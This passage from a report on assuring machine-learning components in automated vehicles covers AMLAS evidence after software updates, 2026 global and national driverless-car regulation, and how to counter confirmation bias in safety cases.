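| New country or weather in the ODD | Hazard analysis, partial domains, data and tests for the new conditions | Results for the old conditions, if the model is unchanged |
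| New decision software | Derivation of the model requirements, vehicle tests | Frame-by-frame results |
| New triggering condition | Safety analysis, share of driving affected, data and tests for that condition | Results for unaffected conditions |

The row on decision software is easy to overlook. If an update makes the car wait for 15 detections instead of 10 before braking, the detector performs exactly as before, but claim 2 needs a new justification. Even if misses are independent, a detector with 80% recall would then make too few detections at about 5.6% of signs, up from less than 0.01%.

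AMLAS requires teams to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A retrained model also needs new verification results, even if the developers added only a few images, because retraining can change any output. Teams can save work by automating the tests and linking each piece of evidence to a model version, so that the software can flag outdated evidence. People must still decide whether the requirements match current road conditions.

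### What the law requires in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for cars that drive without human supervision, which do not apply to driver assistance. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must operate an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human and that the vehicle must store safety-relevant data.

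Under the proposal behind the rules, manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and present a safety case for the entire driving task (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The draft also required them to report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

The rules apply to the ML component only indirectly. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that there is no single performance metric. A manufacturer whose car depends on a learned detector will have to include evidence about that detector in the safety case, but must itself choose and justify the required recall, the dataset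 and the number of test signs.

The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes the secretary of the responsible working party, who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM reported that they would take effect about one month after the vote. The secretary's date is more reliable, so manufacturers in late 2026 are preparing for rules that are not yet in force.

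In the EU, Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and requires a safety management system and reports on vehicles in service. The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to regulating the ML component itself. It requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. But these duties do not apply directly to vehicles under EU type approval. The Commission only has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

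Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the safety of careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for the vehicle as a whole. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for putting the Act fully into effect.

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against existing safety standards and do not need approval before sale. The road-safety agency NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect. The Waymo and Zoox recalls over closed lanes and smoke involved perception software, so the law can apply to an ML component, but only after its weakness is discovered.

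### The objection that arguments invite confirmation bias

AMLAS defines a safety case as a structured argument that provides a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". Critics object that people who have to produce a compelling case will look for evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the type shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

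SMIRK is a smaller example from machine learning. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS but mistakenly concluded that the component met all its requirements, because they compared one result with the wrong limit.

The error is visible only because the argument puts the requirement and the result side by side. A folder of unconnected test reports would have hidden it. But this helps only if somebody compares the numbers, and the structure alone did not ensure that anyone did so before publication.

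A second reply is to have the team write down, before they see any data, the strongest reason to doubt each claim and the result that would make them withdraw it. For the stop-sign detector, the doubt might be that it misses some signs in every frame in which they appear. The team could agree to withdraw claim 1 if the component fails on three or more of 5,000 different signs. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, this would happen in only 1.4% of such tests.

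Independent assessors are the third remedy, and AMLAS already expects verification to be independent of development. But assessors who receive only the finished argument see only the evidence its writers selected. They should also get the raw results and the failed tests, and choose some of the test signs themselves.
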